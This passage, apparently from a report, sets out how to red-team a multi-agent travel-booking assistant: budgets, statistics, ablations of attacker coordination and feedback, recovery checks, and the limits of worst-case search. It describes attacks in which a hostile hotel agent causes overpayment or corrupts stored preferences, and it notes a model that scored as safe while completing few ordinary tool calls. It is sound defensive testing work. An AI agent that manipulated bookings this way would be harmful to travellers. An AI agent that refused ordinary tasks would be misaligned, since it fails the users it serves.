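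The five conditions need 7,000 test bookings and 800 practice bookings. If each booking costs €0.50 in model use, the total is €3,900.

The main measure is the share of travellers with at least one harmful booking in their first ten. Every traveller completes all 14 bookings even if the attack succeeds early, because stopping then would hide repeated and delayed harm. The tester also fixes the number of travellers in advance, because checking the results after every 20 travellers and stopping as soon as a difference looks significant would raise the risk of a false finding from 5% to about 14%.

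The test has three main comparisons, each between the full attack and a version with one ability removed. To keep the overall risk of a false finding near 5%, each comparison should meet a threshold of about 1.7%. The paired example, with a split of 20 to five, would pass with a p-value of 0.4%, but the same totals from different travellers would fail with a p-value of 3%.

The tester uses the last two bookings to measure recovery, comparing overpayment and stored preferences after the clean-up with those in the clean condition. Yang and colleagues found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention.

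The 1,400 ordinary bookings in the clean condition measure how well the assistant does its job, and any defence under test has to run on them too. In TAMAS, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had the highest safety score of the ten models when agents spoke in a fixed order. But on harmless tasks it made only 17% of the required tool calls, the lowest share of any model.

Testing all eight combinations of the three abilities would show what each adds alone, which removing one at a time does not. It could show, for example, whether coordination helps only an attacker that also receives feedback. With the clean condition, this larger test would have nine conditions, require 14,200 bookings and cost €7,100. An operator that can afford it should probably choose it. Either version could add a condition in which the hotel agent brings in a helper, which would begin to cover what tests with fixed membership miss.

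Others can repeat the test only if the tester records the model versions, the settings, the system's starting state and the version of the program that checks the outcome.

### Worst-case search and representative sampling

This design tests a representative sample of travellers against the strongest attack found in the practice phase. The operator can draw realistic requests from past bookings but has no comparable sample of future attackers. The test can therefore estimate how often a particular attack works on typical travellers, but not how many travellers will suffer an attack.

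A worst-case search looks for any attack that works. A confirmed success proves that the harm is possible, but the share of attempts that succeed mostly reflects how the search was run. Arif and colleagues argue for reporting the lowest, mean and highest attack success rates across topologies, because an average can hide a serious weakness. This is good advice, but their highest rate is the worst case only among the three topologies they tested.

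Selecting the best attack also exaggerates its success rate. Suppose a tester runs 20 attacks 50 times each, and every attack has a true ASR of 20%. By luck, the best one will typically succeed in about 30% of its runs. The tester therefore needs to measure the chosen attack again on new cases, which is why the practice bookings do not count towards the result.

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
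|---|---|
| The search finds an attack, and the booking records confirm the harm | An attacker with this access and budget can cause this harm |
| The search finds no working attack | This search failed; another method or a larger budget might succeed |
| The chosen attack harms 55 of 100 new travellers | It would harm roughly 45–65% of similar travellers under the same conditions |
| The chosen attack harms none of 100 new travellers | Its true rate against similar travellers is probably below 3% |
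| Removing coordination reduces the number harmed from 55 to 40, with the paired results above | Coordination made this attack more effective on this system |
| After the clean-up, overpayment is as common as in the clean condition | The test found no lasting harm, though a small or delayed effect could remain |

Which of these results matters most depends on the decision the operator has to make. If a search shows that an outsider can take money from a traveller's card, the operator should fix the flaw before launch, even if the attack rarely works, because the attacker can repeat it. To choose between two defences that both leave some risk of overpayment, the operator needs the rates from the representative sample and the number of ordinary bookings each defence prevents.
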